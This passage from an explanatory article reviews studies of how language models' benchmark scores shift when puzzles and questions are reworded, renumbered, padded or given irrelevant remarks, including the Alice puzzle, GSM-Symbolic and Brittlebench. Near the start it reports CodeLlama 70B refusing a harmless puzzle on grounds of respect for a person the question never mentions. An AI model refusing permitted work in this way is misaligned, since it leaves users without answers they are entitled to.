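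Many wrong answers came with confident explanations. Claude 3 Opus, when told to double-check, gave the brother four sisters and wrote that it "can't find any mistakes in the logic". Command R+ called its wrong result "the definitive answer". CodeLlama 70B refused to answer, giving as its reason respect for a person with Down syndrome, whom the question doesn't mention. When the researchers asked models to reconsider, most attempts failed to find the error. These selected examples don't show how often each kind of explanation occurs, but they illustrate why the people in Zhou and colleagues' study so often accepted wrong answers.

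### What reasoning training changed

In the peer-reviewed version of the study, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) also report on reasoning models. The original puzzle had been public for some time by then, so they used three other versions. The simplest, AIW Friends, replaces siblings with male and female friends and states that everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else and has no other friends. The other two are AIW+ and a puzzle about two overlapping circles of colleagues.

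Reasoning training helped a great deal. On average across the three puzzles, the largest ordinary models scored well below 20%, including DeepSeek V3, from which DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1. Most reasoning models with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored between 30% and 60%, and o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70%. The next table compares results on AIW Friends with results on two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH-500 and the harder AIME 2024.

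| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | AIW Friends (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 64.7 | 89.0 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 58.8 |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 53.7 |
| o1-mini | 63.6 | 90.0 | 52.9 |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 69.0 | 90.0 | 7.0 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 0.3 |

The best result in the table came from s1.1-32B, which its developers trained on only about 1,000 solutions written by DeepSeek R1. Two models that solved at least 90% of MATH-500 almost always failed the question about friends. This is a hard-to-easy inconsistency only in the weaker sense, because solving a competition problem doesn't require counting Alice's friends.

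Accuracy still varied widely between versions of the same problem. DeepSeek R1 solved AIW Friends nearly every time when Alice had four male friends and one female friend, but only 20% of the time when she had three male and six female friends. Both versions name the male friends first. *OpenThoughts* (2025) describes another run of AIW Friends, with 100 answers per version. OpenThinker-32B was right nearly every time with two or four female friends and almost never with six, while the accuracy of o1-preview and o3-mini varied much less.

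But o3-mini's accuracy wasn't steady on every puzzle. In the one about colleagues, Alice has three male and M female colleagues, and Bob has two female colleagues and one male. Matilda belongs to both circles, and the model must work out how many female colleagues she has. She has Alice, the other M − 1 women in Alice's circle and one more woman in Bob's, which again makes M + 1. When M changed from 1 to 6, o3-mini's accuracy fell from over 90% to under 10%, and o1-preview's from over 80% to under 60%.

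All these drops occurred when the number of women or girls went up. The method is the same in every version of a template, but a model that lists people one by one has more to keep track of when there are six, so larger numbers may make the puzzle slightly harder. But size can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers added 60 to the numbers in the original puzzle, the numbers of sisters ranged only from 61 to 66, yet ordinary models still did much better on some versions than on others.

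### How far the result reaches

The study began with a puzzle that Nezhurina had seen several models fail. Because the puzzle was chosen for that reason, the results can prove that such failures exist but can't show how common they are among simple questions. The versions about friends and colleagues show that the findings don't depend on one sentence about siblings. But these versions closely resemble the original, with the same M + 1 answer and only four to six sets of numbers each. Nezhurina and colleagues call the lack of variety a key limitation. They also note that GPT-4o's success rate varied by 0.67 across versions of the puzzle but by only 0.07 in tests of school arithmetic made from templates. However, the second figure compares averages over many problems, which can hide large swings on individual ones.

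It is easy to forget Alice, so some people see the puzzle as a trick question, and Llama 3 70B called it "a classic lateral thinking puzzle" before counting Alice as her own sister. The trick alone doesn't explain the results, because someone who forgets Alice when she has four sisters should also forget her when she has one, and GPT-4 made the mistake in only one of these cases. Unstated half-siblings also can't explain the failures on AIW Friends, which spells out who is friends with whom. The researchers say that adults and arguably even children can solve the Alice puzzle easily, but they report no test of people, so the human error rate is unknown.

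Models of 2026 can make the opposite mistake of looking for a trick where there is none. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares riddles that need an inventive answer with versions that don't. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 98.8% on the real riddles to 30.1% on the plain versions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell only from 97.8% to 91.1%. A model that correctly counts Alice may therefore have recognised a type of riddle, and might do worse on a similar question without a catch.

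Success on the original puzzle is also hard to interpret because the puzzle has been public since May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out that June and solved all but the six-sister version nearly every time. It did equally well when Bob replaced Alice. But it did badly on a variant called AIW Extended, which was still unpublished at the time. In one example, Alice and Bob are siblings, Bob has six brothers, Alice has three sisters, and the question is how many brothers Alice has (seven).

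The researchers suspected that Claude's training data had included the original puzzle. To test whether this could produce such a pattern, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of it. The model went from almost no correct answers to nearly 100% on most versions, with either Alice or Bob, but still did poorly on AIW Extended. Contamination could explain Claude's results, but the experiment doesn't show that it does. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released within weeks of the puzzle's publication, which left little time to train on it. Claude 3 Opus, released before the puzzle was public, also did much worse on AIW Extended than on the original. The extended version may simply be harder for these models.

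No results on the AIW puzzles appear to have been published for models released in 2026. The newest model in the study from a leading company is o3-mini, released in January 2025. The 2026 survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* still illustrates the puzzle with the wrong answer that Claude 3 Opus gave in the original experiments. If a current model solved the original puzzle, the result would reveal little, because its developers may have trained it on the puzzle. A new test would therefore need unpublished versions and many more sets of numbers.

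## School arithmetic with changed names, numbers and added remarks

A few months after the Alice puzzle appeared, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 models on variants of 100 questions from GSM8K, the benchmark of school word problems. Each question had 50 sets of names and numbers instead of four, which made 5,000 variants in total. The researchers, nearly all at Apple, concluded that language models probably copy reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason. The study drew millions of views online, and other researchers began to check its statistics within weeks.

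### One template and its variants

In one of the original questions, Sophie has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys, and the question is how many balls were in the tube. In a 2025 paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Mirzadeh and colleagues printed the template for this question, with blanks for the name, the relative and all the numbers. A program fills in the three known quantities with numbers between 5 and 100 and the total with a number between 100 and 500. The answer must be between 85 and 200, and together with the three known quantities it must add up to the total.

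| Version | Blocks | Stuffed animals | Rings | All toys | Bouncy balls (answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with Sophie | 31 | 8 | 9 | 62 | 14 |
| Variant from the test, with Valeria | 71 | 47 | 30 | 238 | 90 |
| Another variant the template allows | 12 | 40 | 25 | 200 | 123 |

To solve any version, you add up the known toys and subtract the sum from the total. The researchers read ten random variants of every template, and looked again at any variant that fewer than two models had solved.

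Every prompt began with eight worked examples and asked the model to think step by step. The temperature was zero, except for o1-mini and o1-preview, which didn't offer that setting. To measure how much a model's score varied, the researchers made 50 tests of 100 questions, each test using one variant from each template. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's were about 15 points apart.

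Average scores were also lower on the variants than on the originals for 22 of the 25 models. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that all models got worse, but three improved in their results. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers, and changing both affected them most. The researchers suspected contamination because the originals had been public for years and most models scored near the top of their range on them.

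### Longer questions and remarks that change nothing

The researchers also made some questions longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $6 + $25 = $31. An added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the call costs $6 + $7.50 + $10.50 = $24. A second clause takes 25% off any bill above $10, which reduces the cost to $18.

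The problems in a separate test, GSM-NoOp, include an added remark that sounds relevant but has no effect on the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. The smaller kiwis still count, so the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

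The table shows the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models.

| Model | 100 originals | Variants | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| Gemma2-27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
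| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |

Changing the names and numbers made almost no difference to GPT-4o's score, but adding an irrelevant remark lowered it by more than 30 points. Models often turned such remarks into arithmetic operations. In one question, Liam buys school supplies at current prices, with the added remark that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90.

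Worked examples didn't solve the problem. In one experiment, the eight examples before the question were all versions of that same question without the remark, so the model only had to repeat the calculation with new numbers. The stronger models did no better than before, although some weaker ones improved a lot. In another experiment, the examples were different questions that included irrelevant remarks, with solutions that didn't use those remarks. Llama3-8B's score didn't change, and Phi-3's fell slightly.

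Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as the use of logical steps to reach a new goal. They hypothesise that current models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead match questions to similar questions and solutions learned during training. On this view, new numbers make the match worse, and extra clauses make a good match harder to find. A remark about a discount would lead a model to multiply because school problems about discounts usually require multiplication.

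### How much of the drop was chance

Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov were the first to test these claims in detail, in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), starting with the spread of scores. The variance formula from the Alice study gives the spread expected on 100 questions if a model has the same chance of answering each one correctly, independently of the others. For Phi-3.5-mini, which averaged 82.1%, the formula gives a standard deviation of 3.8 points, and the actual figure was 3.4. For GPT-4o it gives 2.2 points, and the actual figure was 1.9. Both models' scores therefore varied slightly less than independent random slips would produce.

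Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that they didn't think random slips were the right comparison. Someone who understands a question should solve it whatever the names are, and someone who doesn't should fail every time. An ideal reasoner would therefore always miss the same questions, like Model B from the first section. Its score wouldn't vary when only the names changed, whereas Gemma2-9B's did. The researchers accept that people make slips too, but expect very few on sums this simple.

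*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) later reran the test and shows how often models come near this ideal. Gemma2-27B, the largest model tested, got either all or none of the 51 versions right for 56 of the 100 templates and had mixed results on the other 44. Roughly that many mixed results could come from rare slips, since a model with a 1% chance of error on each version would have mixed results on about 40% of templates. Gemma-7B had mixed results on 90%, which takes a much higher error rate.

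The drop in the average score raises a different statistical problem, because each model's score on the originals comes from a single test of 100 questions. Phi-3.5-mini got 88 right, and a 95% confidence interval around that result runs from about 80% to 93%, which includes its average of 82.1% on the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues had tested the difference as if the 88% were exact. When Ivanova and colleagues allowed for the uncertainty in each model's original score, only three of the 25 models were significantly worse on the variants, and one was significantly better. Mirzadeh and colleagues agree that their results aren't significant under these assumptions, but they don't share the assumptions.

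A drop that isn't significant for each model alone may still be real for the group, so in their ICLR Blogposts article, Ivanova and colleagues also tested seven models together, one from each of seven families. They found weak evidence of a drop both with the largest model in each family and with the smallest, with one-sided p-values of 0.023 and 0.039.

Długosz and colleagues went further by running the models again. They tested 20 of the 25, all with openly available weights and at most 27 billion parameters, and left out OpenAI's models. Their statistical model gives every template its own level of difficulty, so it treats 50 variants of one question as related rather than as 50 separate pieces of evidence:

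log(p / (1 − p)) = difficulty of the template + v × (1 for a variant, 0 for an original)

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and v measures how much the odds change when the question is a variant. To see how much v depends on which questions were in the test, the researchers redrew the set of templates at random 2,000 times and estimated v for each set. The drop was significant for eight of the 20 models. Running 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold can be expected to produce about one false alarm, and after a correction for this, only Phi-2's drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%, was still significant.

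The other 12 models may also have had a real drop. Nineteen of the 20 scored lower on the variants, and with only 100 original questions, a drop of seven points can easily fail to reach statistical significance, as it did for Meta's instruction-following version of Llama3-8B. The 19 results aren't independent, though, because all the models answered the same questions.

The rerun also casts doubt on some of the original figures. Mirzadeh and colleagues report exactly the same average and spread on the variants for five base models as for the versions trained to follow instructions. Two different models are very unlikely to match to the second decimal, so some of these entries may be copying errors. One of them produced the largest drop in the study, Gemma-7B's fall from 50.0% to 25.6%. In the rerun, Gemma-7B scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the variants. Another produced the only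 significant improvement, by Llama3-8B, which became a drop of 7.6 points in the rerun. Other scores also differed, by as much as 22 points on the originals. Długosz and colleagues suggest that developers may have updated the models since 2024, or that small differences in prompt layout contributed.

### Larger numbers in the variants

The template made from Sophie's question can't generate the original question, because the original total of 62 is below the template's minimum of 100 and the original answer of 14 is below its minimum of 85. The researchers had checked that the original numbers met each template's conditions, but this template's only condition is that the toys add up to the total, which they do.

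Ivanova and colleagues estimated how much the choice of number ranges could matter by testing two models on plain additions. Phi-3.5-mini had an 82.1% chance of getting all three sums in such a problem right with numbers from the template's ranges, and an 86.6% chance with smaller ranges that include the original values. The 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points that Phi-3.5-mini lost on the variants. For Llama3-8B, the ranges made a difference of less than one point. These estimates cover a single template, so they don't show how much of the overall drop comes from arithmetic.

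Mirzadeh and colleagues had also examined arithmetic errors and thought them unimportant. In Gemma2-9B's written solutions, 98.9% of the equations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. But in a solution with four equations, those rates give a 95.7% chance of getting all four right on GSM8K and a 93.4% chance on the variants. That difference of 2.3 points would account for slightly less than a third of Gemma2-9B's drop.

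Długosz and colleagues measured the size of the numbers across the whole test. They took every whole number written in digits in a question and added up the logarithms:

γ = Σ log₁₀ n

A number's logarithm goes up by one when the number is multiplied by ten, so γ roughly tracks the total digit count. Sophie's question contains 31, 8, 9 and 62, and its γ is 1.49 + 0.90 + 0.95 + 1.79 = 5.1. Valeria's contains 71, 47, 30 and 238, for a γ of 7.4. γ leaves out fractions, decimals and carries, so it captures only part of what makes a calculation hard.

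The numbers in the variants were clearly larger overall. The share of numbers below a given size was up to 12 percentage points lower in the variants than in the originals. When the researchers added γ to their statistical model for the eight language models with a significant drop, larger numbers went with lower accuracy in four. For Phi-3.5-mini, each extra point of γ multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.74. The step from Sophie's numbers to Valeria's would therefore roughly halve the odds, for example lowering the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 82%.

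After this adjustment, the drop was still significant for Phi-2, Gemma2-9B, Llama3-8B and Mathstral, Mistral's mathematics model. For the other four models, including Phi-3.5-mini, the remaining difference could be chance.

One of the answers to Valeria's question shows how an arithmetic mistake can look like a failure to understand. Mistral-7B correctly began by adding the three known quantities, but got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted the total of 238 from this sum, rather than the other way round, and got −80. Because a negative number of balls is impossible, it answered that the question contained an error.

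### What changing the prompt did

If a model's method is right and only its arithmetic is wrong, it should do better when a computer does the arithmetic. Długosz and colleagues tested this on the eight models by rewriting the solutions to the eight worked examples in four formats. Two were in prose, one with plain steps and one under the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution". The other two were short Python programs, one with those three parts and one without. With the Python formats, the model wrote a program and a computer ran it to get the answer.

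The table shows results for four of the models, with accuracy on the originals first and on the variants second, in percent.

| Model | Original format | Plain steps | Headings | Plain program | Program in three parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0 / 39.7 | 45.0 / 37.0 | 63.0 / 46.0 | 63.0 / 66.6 | 66.0 / 63.8 |
| Gemma2-9B | 69.0 / 61.1 | 67.0 / 61.5 | 72.0 / 71.2 | 68.0 / 65.8 | 68.0 / 67.9 |
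| Gemma-2B | 19.0 / 12.0 | 21.0 / 10.9 | 12.0 / 14.5 | 14.0 / 13.4 | 16.0 / 13.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 55.0 / 47.4 | 21.0 / 16.6 | 16.0 / 13.2 | 48.0 / 55.1 | 49.0 / 49.9 |

Only Phi-2's drop remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it disappeared when the model wrote programs. Its accuracy on the variants rose from 39.7% to 66.6%, so it could set up many of the calculations that it had got wrong in prose. The size of the numbers also stopped mattering for all eight models in the Python formats. Some of Phi-2's mistakes were not arithmetic. In one question, a hired car costs $13 for the first paid hour and twice that for each later hour, with five paid hours in all. Phi-2 doubled the price every hour and continued past the fortieth hour.

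The headings nearly closed the gap for Gemma2-9B, mostly by raising its score on the variants by ten points. Larger numbers hadn't hurt this model or Mathstral in the original format. The only explanation Długosz and colleagues found for these two was that the models had learned patterns from their training data, as Mirzadeh and colleagues had proposed for all models.

The evidence for the other explanations is weaker. The researchers suggest that headings helped Gemma-2B keep track of which number belonged to which object. But its gap closed mainly because its score on the originals fell from 19 to 12, a difference of seven questions. Llama3-8B often gave no answer in the two new prose formats, perhaps because it couldn't follow an unfamiliar layout and solve the problem at the same time. A gap can also shrink because a model now fails nearly every question.

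Długosz and colleagues present these explanations as hypotheses and note that a model may do well in a format only because that format was common in its training data. They didn't test newer or larger models, longer questions or irrelevant remarks.

### Remarks that might matter after all

Ivanova and colleagues found that the drop caused by irrelevant remarks was statistically significant for every model. They also pointed out that the drop supports the pattern-matching theory less than it seems to. A model that only matched patterns should have done better when given eight solved versions of the same question, but the stronger models didn't.

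Another objection is that some of the remarks may have been relevant. Apple released the templates and their variants but not the questions with remarks, so outsiders couldn't check them. In March 2026 Benjamin Sturgeon tried to reproduce the result. He had Claude Opus 4.6 write a new remark for each of 1,000 variants, ten from every template, using the three published examples as a guide. Removing malformed ones left 945. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus then sorted the remarks into irrelevant, ambiguous and relevant. Sturgeon later posted the checked questions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

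One of the ambiguous remarks, added to a question about basketball, is that officials later reviewed three of Qasim's baskets and counted them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. Suppose the question asks how many points Qasim scored with ten three-point baskets. Without the remark the answer is 30, and the remark wasn't supposed to change it. But if three of the ten baskets were worth only two points, he scored 27, and a careful reader would probably give that answer.

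By contrast, a remark that a shop takes 15% off orders of 50 or more anchors is truly irrelevant if the customer buys only 20. At $3 each, the bill is $60. If a model takes off 15% and answers $51, the mistake can't be blamed on the wording.

Sturgeon tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 with the original study's eight worked examples. With all 945 remarks included, the large drop in scores recurred. GPT-5.5 had judged only 117 of the remarks (12%) truly irrelevant, and on those questions the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which could be chance. GPT-4o was also in the original study, where it lost more than 30 points, so its much better result on the selected questions can't come from two years of progress in AI.

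The two auditing models often disagreed. Claude Opus accepted 36% of the remarks, three times as many as GPT-5.5. Their agreement was 0.32, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. But the drop disappeared with either model's selection, so their disagreement matters less. The sample of 117 questions is too small to rule out a drop of three or four points, but large enough to rule out one of 30.

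A more serious weakness is that language models did the sorting. A model that tends to treat small kiwis as possibly excluded from the count may label the remark about them ambiguous, and the audit then removes the questions that models get wrong. Sturgeon regards remarks about undersized fruit as possible hints, since people seldom mention a detail for no reason. That is a fair point about conversation, but school tests often include details that pupils should ignore. Nobody has reported how many people would subtract the small kiwis, which would show whether models misread such questions or read them as people do.

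Machine-written remarks may also differ from Apple's. The unsorted ones produced a similar drop, which suggests but doesn't prove that the two sets are alike. At least one published example shows a model making a plain mistake, because the question about Liam's school supplies gives the current prices and asks what he should pay now. So some of the original failures were real, but nobody can say what share without the data.

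### What survives of each claim

Scores vary when only names and numbers change, and a single result on 100 questions is a rough estimate, so Mirzadeh and colleagues were right to recommend many variants over one fixed test. But the amount of variation is evidence against reasoning only if one expects a reasoner never to make mistakes.

Changing the numbers probably does lower the scores of some small models, but GPT-4o showed no drop. Most of the small models with a significant drop lost about seven or eight points, and larger numbers explain part of that. Contamination may explain some of the rest, but none of these studies looked at training data.

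The finding that added clauses lower scores has held up best, and arithmetic errors are too rare to explain it. In Gemma2-9B's solutions to questions with two added clauses, 97.1% of the equations were correct. If such a solution has six equations instead of four, arithmetic errors would lower the score by about ten points, but Gemma2-9B's score fell by 37. The drop isn't brittleness, though, because questions with more steps are harder. The spread of scores also grew with each clause, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a sign that matching patterns was getting harder. Ivanova and colleagues showed that the lower scores alone explain the wider spread, because chance variation is greatest when a model gets half the questions right.

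Mirzadeh and colleagues also trained Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 questions with one added clause each. The model got slightly better at questions with one added clause but worse at questions with two, and they concluded that more training data of this kind wouldn't improve reasoning. Yet o1-preview, a reasoning model, was no less accurate on the longer questions.

Models from 2024 acted on many irrelevant remarks, but the size of the published drop in scores depends on questions that only Apple has seen. None of these results shows that language models don't reason. Phi-2 lost a third of its score when the numbers changed, and recovered the loss when a computer did the arithmetic.

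## Whole benchmarks reworded without changing the meaning

Changing the numbers in an arithmetic problem can make it harder, so a lower score on the new version doesn't show that wording matters. To test the effect of wording alone, researchers can rephrase a question while keeping its content the same. In 2025 and 2026, several teams did this to entire benchmarks of general knowledge and reading. Rewriting tens of thousands of questions by hand is impractical, so they used language models, which may have lost part of the meaning of some questions.

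### Five paraphrases of every question

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. These included MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from history to law, and others that covered school science and reading passages from English exams. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions, and the four answer options were left unchanged. The models had to reply with only the number of an option. The researchers took the most probable token as the answer, so there was no random sampling.

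A model that responded only to meaning would pick the same option in all six versions of a question. On average the models did so for 70% to 85% of questions, depending on the benchmark. Some changes of answer don't affect the score, because a model can switch from one wrong option to another.

The researchers built 1,000 mixed versions of each benchmark, randomly picking either the original wording or one of five paraphrases for each question. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did better on the original wording than on a typical mixed version, five did about equally well and one did worse. The average score across all models and benchmarks was about 59% on the original questions and 54% on both the first and the fifth paraphrase, although these figures may not cover exactly the same questions.

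Consistent models weren't always accurate. Six of the models scored about 24% with nearly identical results, as they would if they always chose the same option. Among models of up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51). Among larger models, consistency and accuracy rose together (0.79).

Lunardi and colleagues haven't checked the paraphrases by hand. Their argument that the meaning survived is indirect. They found that each added paraphrase produced more disagreement, regardless of order, but paraphrases that changed the meaning would do the same. They also instructed GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment naturally. In HellaSwag, one of the benchmarks, a model must choose which of four endings continues an unfinished passage, so a paraphrase that finishes the passage could leave no ending that fits.

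A smaller test shows that this worry is realistic. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) had two models with 7 billion parameters rewrite about 600 school science questions for each other. Both scored 6 to 10 points lower on the rewritten questions. These questions had passed automatic checks, but Navarro Carranza read some of them and found that the paraphrasing model had added or left out information. In both this study and the larger one, it is unknown how much of the drop comes from such questions.

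Contamination could also explain part of the drop in scores. Lunardi and colleagues found that more models lost points on older benchmarks, which have had longer to leak into training data. But with only six benchmarks, the correlation of −0.33 could easily be due to chance.

### Synonyms and sentence structure

A paraphrase usually changes both the words and the grammar. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tests the two changes separately by rewording each question once with synonyms and once with a different sentence structure. It tests 23 models on MMLU, on AMEGA's 135 open questions about clinical cases, and on 1,000 questions from SQuAD, where the model has to find the answer in a Wikipedia passage.

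Llama 3.3 70B wrote both versions. For the first, the researchers told it to substitute synonyms but keep technical terms. For the second, a program analysed each sentence's grammar to find which changes were possible, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. Llama then made the change and kept the words otherwise intact.

One MMLU question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more to survival than others. The correct option is "Hierarchy of needs". The synonym version changed this to "Ladder of necessities" and changed the wrong option "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". Both original options name theories, and a psychology student who knows those theories well might hesitate over the new names. The version with changed grammar did not change any of the four options.

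Replacing words with synonyms lowered MMLU scores by 7.7 points on average, and changing the grammar lowered them by 1.6. On SQuAD, where the researchers kept the answer in the passage from being replaced, the two losses were much closer, at 3.4 and 2.7 points. On AMEGA, which is scored out of 50, they were 1.25 and 0.54 points. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface patterns of words than on an abstract grasp of grammar. But damaged answer options could more simply explain part of the MMLU result, and the researchers report no human check of the rewritten questions.

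They also report that the drop on MMLU grew with model size (a correlation of 0.84), and conclude that larger models are less robust on it. But a model that scores close to guessing has fewer points to lose. GPT-OSS-120B fell by 9.7 points from 86.1%, and Llama 3.2 3B by 7.0 points from 58.0%. Since guessing gives 25%, the large model lost about 16% of its lead over guessing and the small one 21%. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models lost fewer points even before adjusting for guessing.

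### Whether rankings survive

Many people use benchmarks to choose between models, and for that purpose a drop shared by all models does no harm. Lunardi and colleagues found that rankings stayed largely the same. Kostić and colleagues call leaderboards unstable. Both teams used the same measure, Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of models. If there are no ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

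The 23 models form 253 pairs, so a τ of 0.98 means that two or three pairs reversed order. The table gives the results of Kostić and colleagues, with the approximate number of reversed pairs in brackets.

| Benchmark | τ with synonyms | τ with changed grammar |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.98 (3) | 0.99 (1) |
| SQuAD | 0.93 (9) | 0.87 (16) |
| AMEGA | 0.89 (14) | 0.87 (16) |

The studies agree on MMLU, the only benchmark both teams used. Lunardi and colleagues found values above 0.9 on all six of their benchmarks, so the disagreement is about SQuAD and AMEGA. It also comes partly from the standard applied. Kostić and colleagues count two rankings as strictly equivalent only if they can be confident that τ is above 0.9, and even the 0.93 for SQuAD doesn't meet that standard.

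Rewording changes the order of two models when the higher-scoring one loses enough extra points to fall below the other. In the study by Lunardi and colleagues, the gaps between models were large, with average scores from 24% to 87%. MMLU scores in the other study were spread just as widely, and most of the capable models lost a similar amount, between 7 and 10 points, when words were replaced with synonyms. On AMEGA, by contrast, 15 of the 23 models scored between 34 and 40 points.

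GPT-4.1 Nano, for example, fell from eighth to twelfth place on SQuAD when synonyms replaced the original words. Before the rewording, the models in eighth and twelfth place were only 0.4 points apart on the measure that gives partial credit for answers with a similar meaning. Kostić and colleagues attribute the unstable rankings to the complexity of the tasks, but closely bunched scores and fewer questions would also make rankings unstable on simple tasks.

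### Typos, quotation marks and personas

Neither study covers the untidy prompts that people actually type. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, a study from Meta that the researchers revised in October, applied four kinds of change to six multiple-choice benchmarks:

- **Changes to words:** typos, missing short words such as "of", extra spaces, and words split in two or run together.
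- **Padding:** five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text.
- **Additions to the prompt:** for example a persona or an emotional appeal.
- **Paraphrases:** with new words, new grammar or both, written by GPT-4o.

The researchers count a change as harmless if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to find it. Three experts checked samples of the riskiest word changes. GPT-5 then judged 2,400 altered questions and found five that could no longer be answered reliably, for instance because the change had broken up "greater than". The experts and GPT-5 agreed 94% of the time. Experts also rated the paraphrases, giving 4 or 5 out of 5 about 98% of the time. None of the other large rewording studies described here checked its questions as thoroughly.

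The table shows the average accuracy of six of the eight models, in percent, when the prompt contains no worked examples.

| Model | Original | Typos | Quotation marks | Persona | Paraphrase with new words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 74.4 | 76.8 | 77.7 | 78.6 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 64.7 | 73.2 | 70.0 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 74.0 | 76.9 | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 70.0 | 62.0 | 78.5 | 78.3 |
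| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 58.9 | 59.8 | 65.4 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 34.2 | 21.9 | 28.7 | 46.2 |

Typos hurt every model, although the default setting is harsh, giving each word a 50% chance of a typo. Paraphrasing did little harm except to GPT-5, and both Llama 3.1 models did better on the paraphrases. GPT-5's worst loss to paraphrasing was 5.7 points, but the loss varied so much between benchmarks that the confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 12.4. GPT-5 was also run with minimal reasoning.

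Llama 3.3 70B's score fell by 0.8 points here when the questions used new words. In the study by Kostić and colleagues, its MMLU score fell by 9.3 points when words were replaced with synonyms chosen by a compressed copy of the same model. The benchmarks differ, but a gap this large suggests that the size of the drop depends heavily on how much the questions are rewritten.

Romanou and colleagues summarise their findings as drops of up to 12%, but the tables in their October revision contain larger ones. Quotation marks halved the score of Llama 3.1 8B, and when the prompt included worked examples, they lowered it from 33.1% to 10.7%. Most of these questions have four or five options, so random guessing would score much higher than 10.7%. A model that misunderstands a question should still sometimes pick the right option. More likely, the marking program couldn't read many of the answers,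 because it looks for a letter inside a special tag.

The effect is similar in code. When the researchers split words in programming tasks, models copied the broken words into their programs, writing "numbe r" for a variable called "number". The logic was often intact, but the code wouldn't run, and Qwen3 32B's score fell from 37.2% to 0.9%.

### Correct answers marked wrong

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that how answers were marked explains much of the sensitivity found in earlier studies. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 sets of instructions, which varied the phrasing of the request and the labels of the options but left the questions unchanged.

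On a school science benchmark, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions when it was scored by a common shortcut, in which a program compares the probabilities the model gives to each option instead of reading an answer. When the model answered freely and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether its answer matched the correct one, the standard deviation of its accuracy fell from 28 points to about half a point. The average rank correlation between the orderings of four open models under different instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark, the marking program could already recognise equivalent expressions, and its results agreed with those of the judging model.

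This is strong evidence about instructions and answer formats, and it probably applies to some of the padding results above. It is weaker evidence about reworded questions. Lunardi and colleagues changed only the question and left the request for a number unchanged, so trouble with the format is less likely to have caused the changed answers they found.

Marking also affects rankings. Romanou and colleagues report that a single change altered the order of their six open models in 63% of cases. Six models form 15 pairs, and a swap in any one pair counts as an altered order. The average rank correlation with the original order was between 0.80 and 0.91 for most kinds of change. It fell to 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks, which are the changes most likely to interfere with the format of an answer.

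### Splitting the variance

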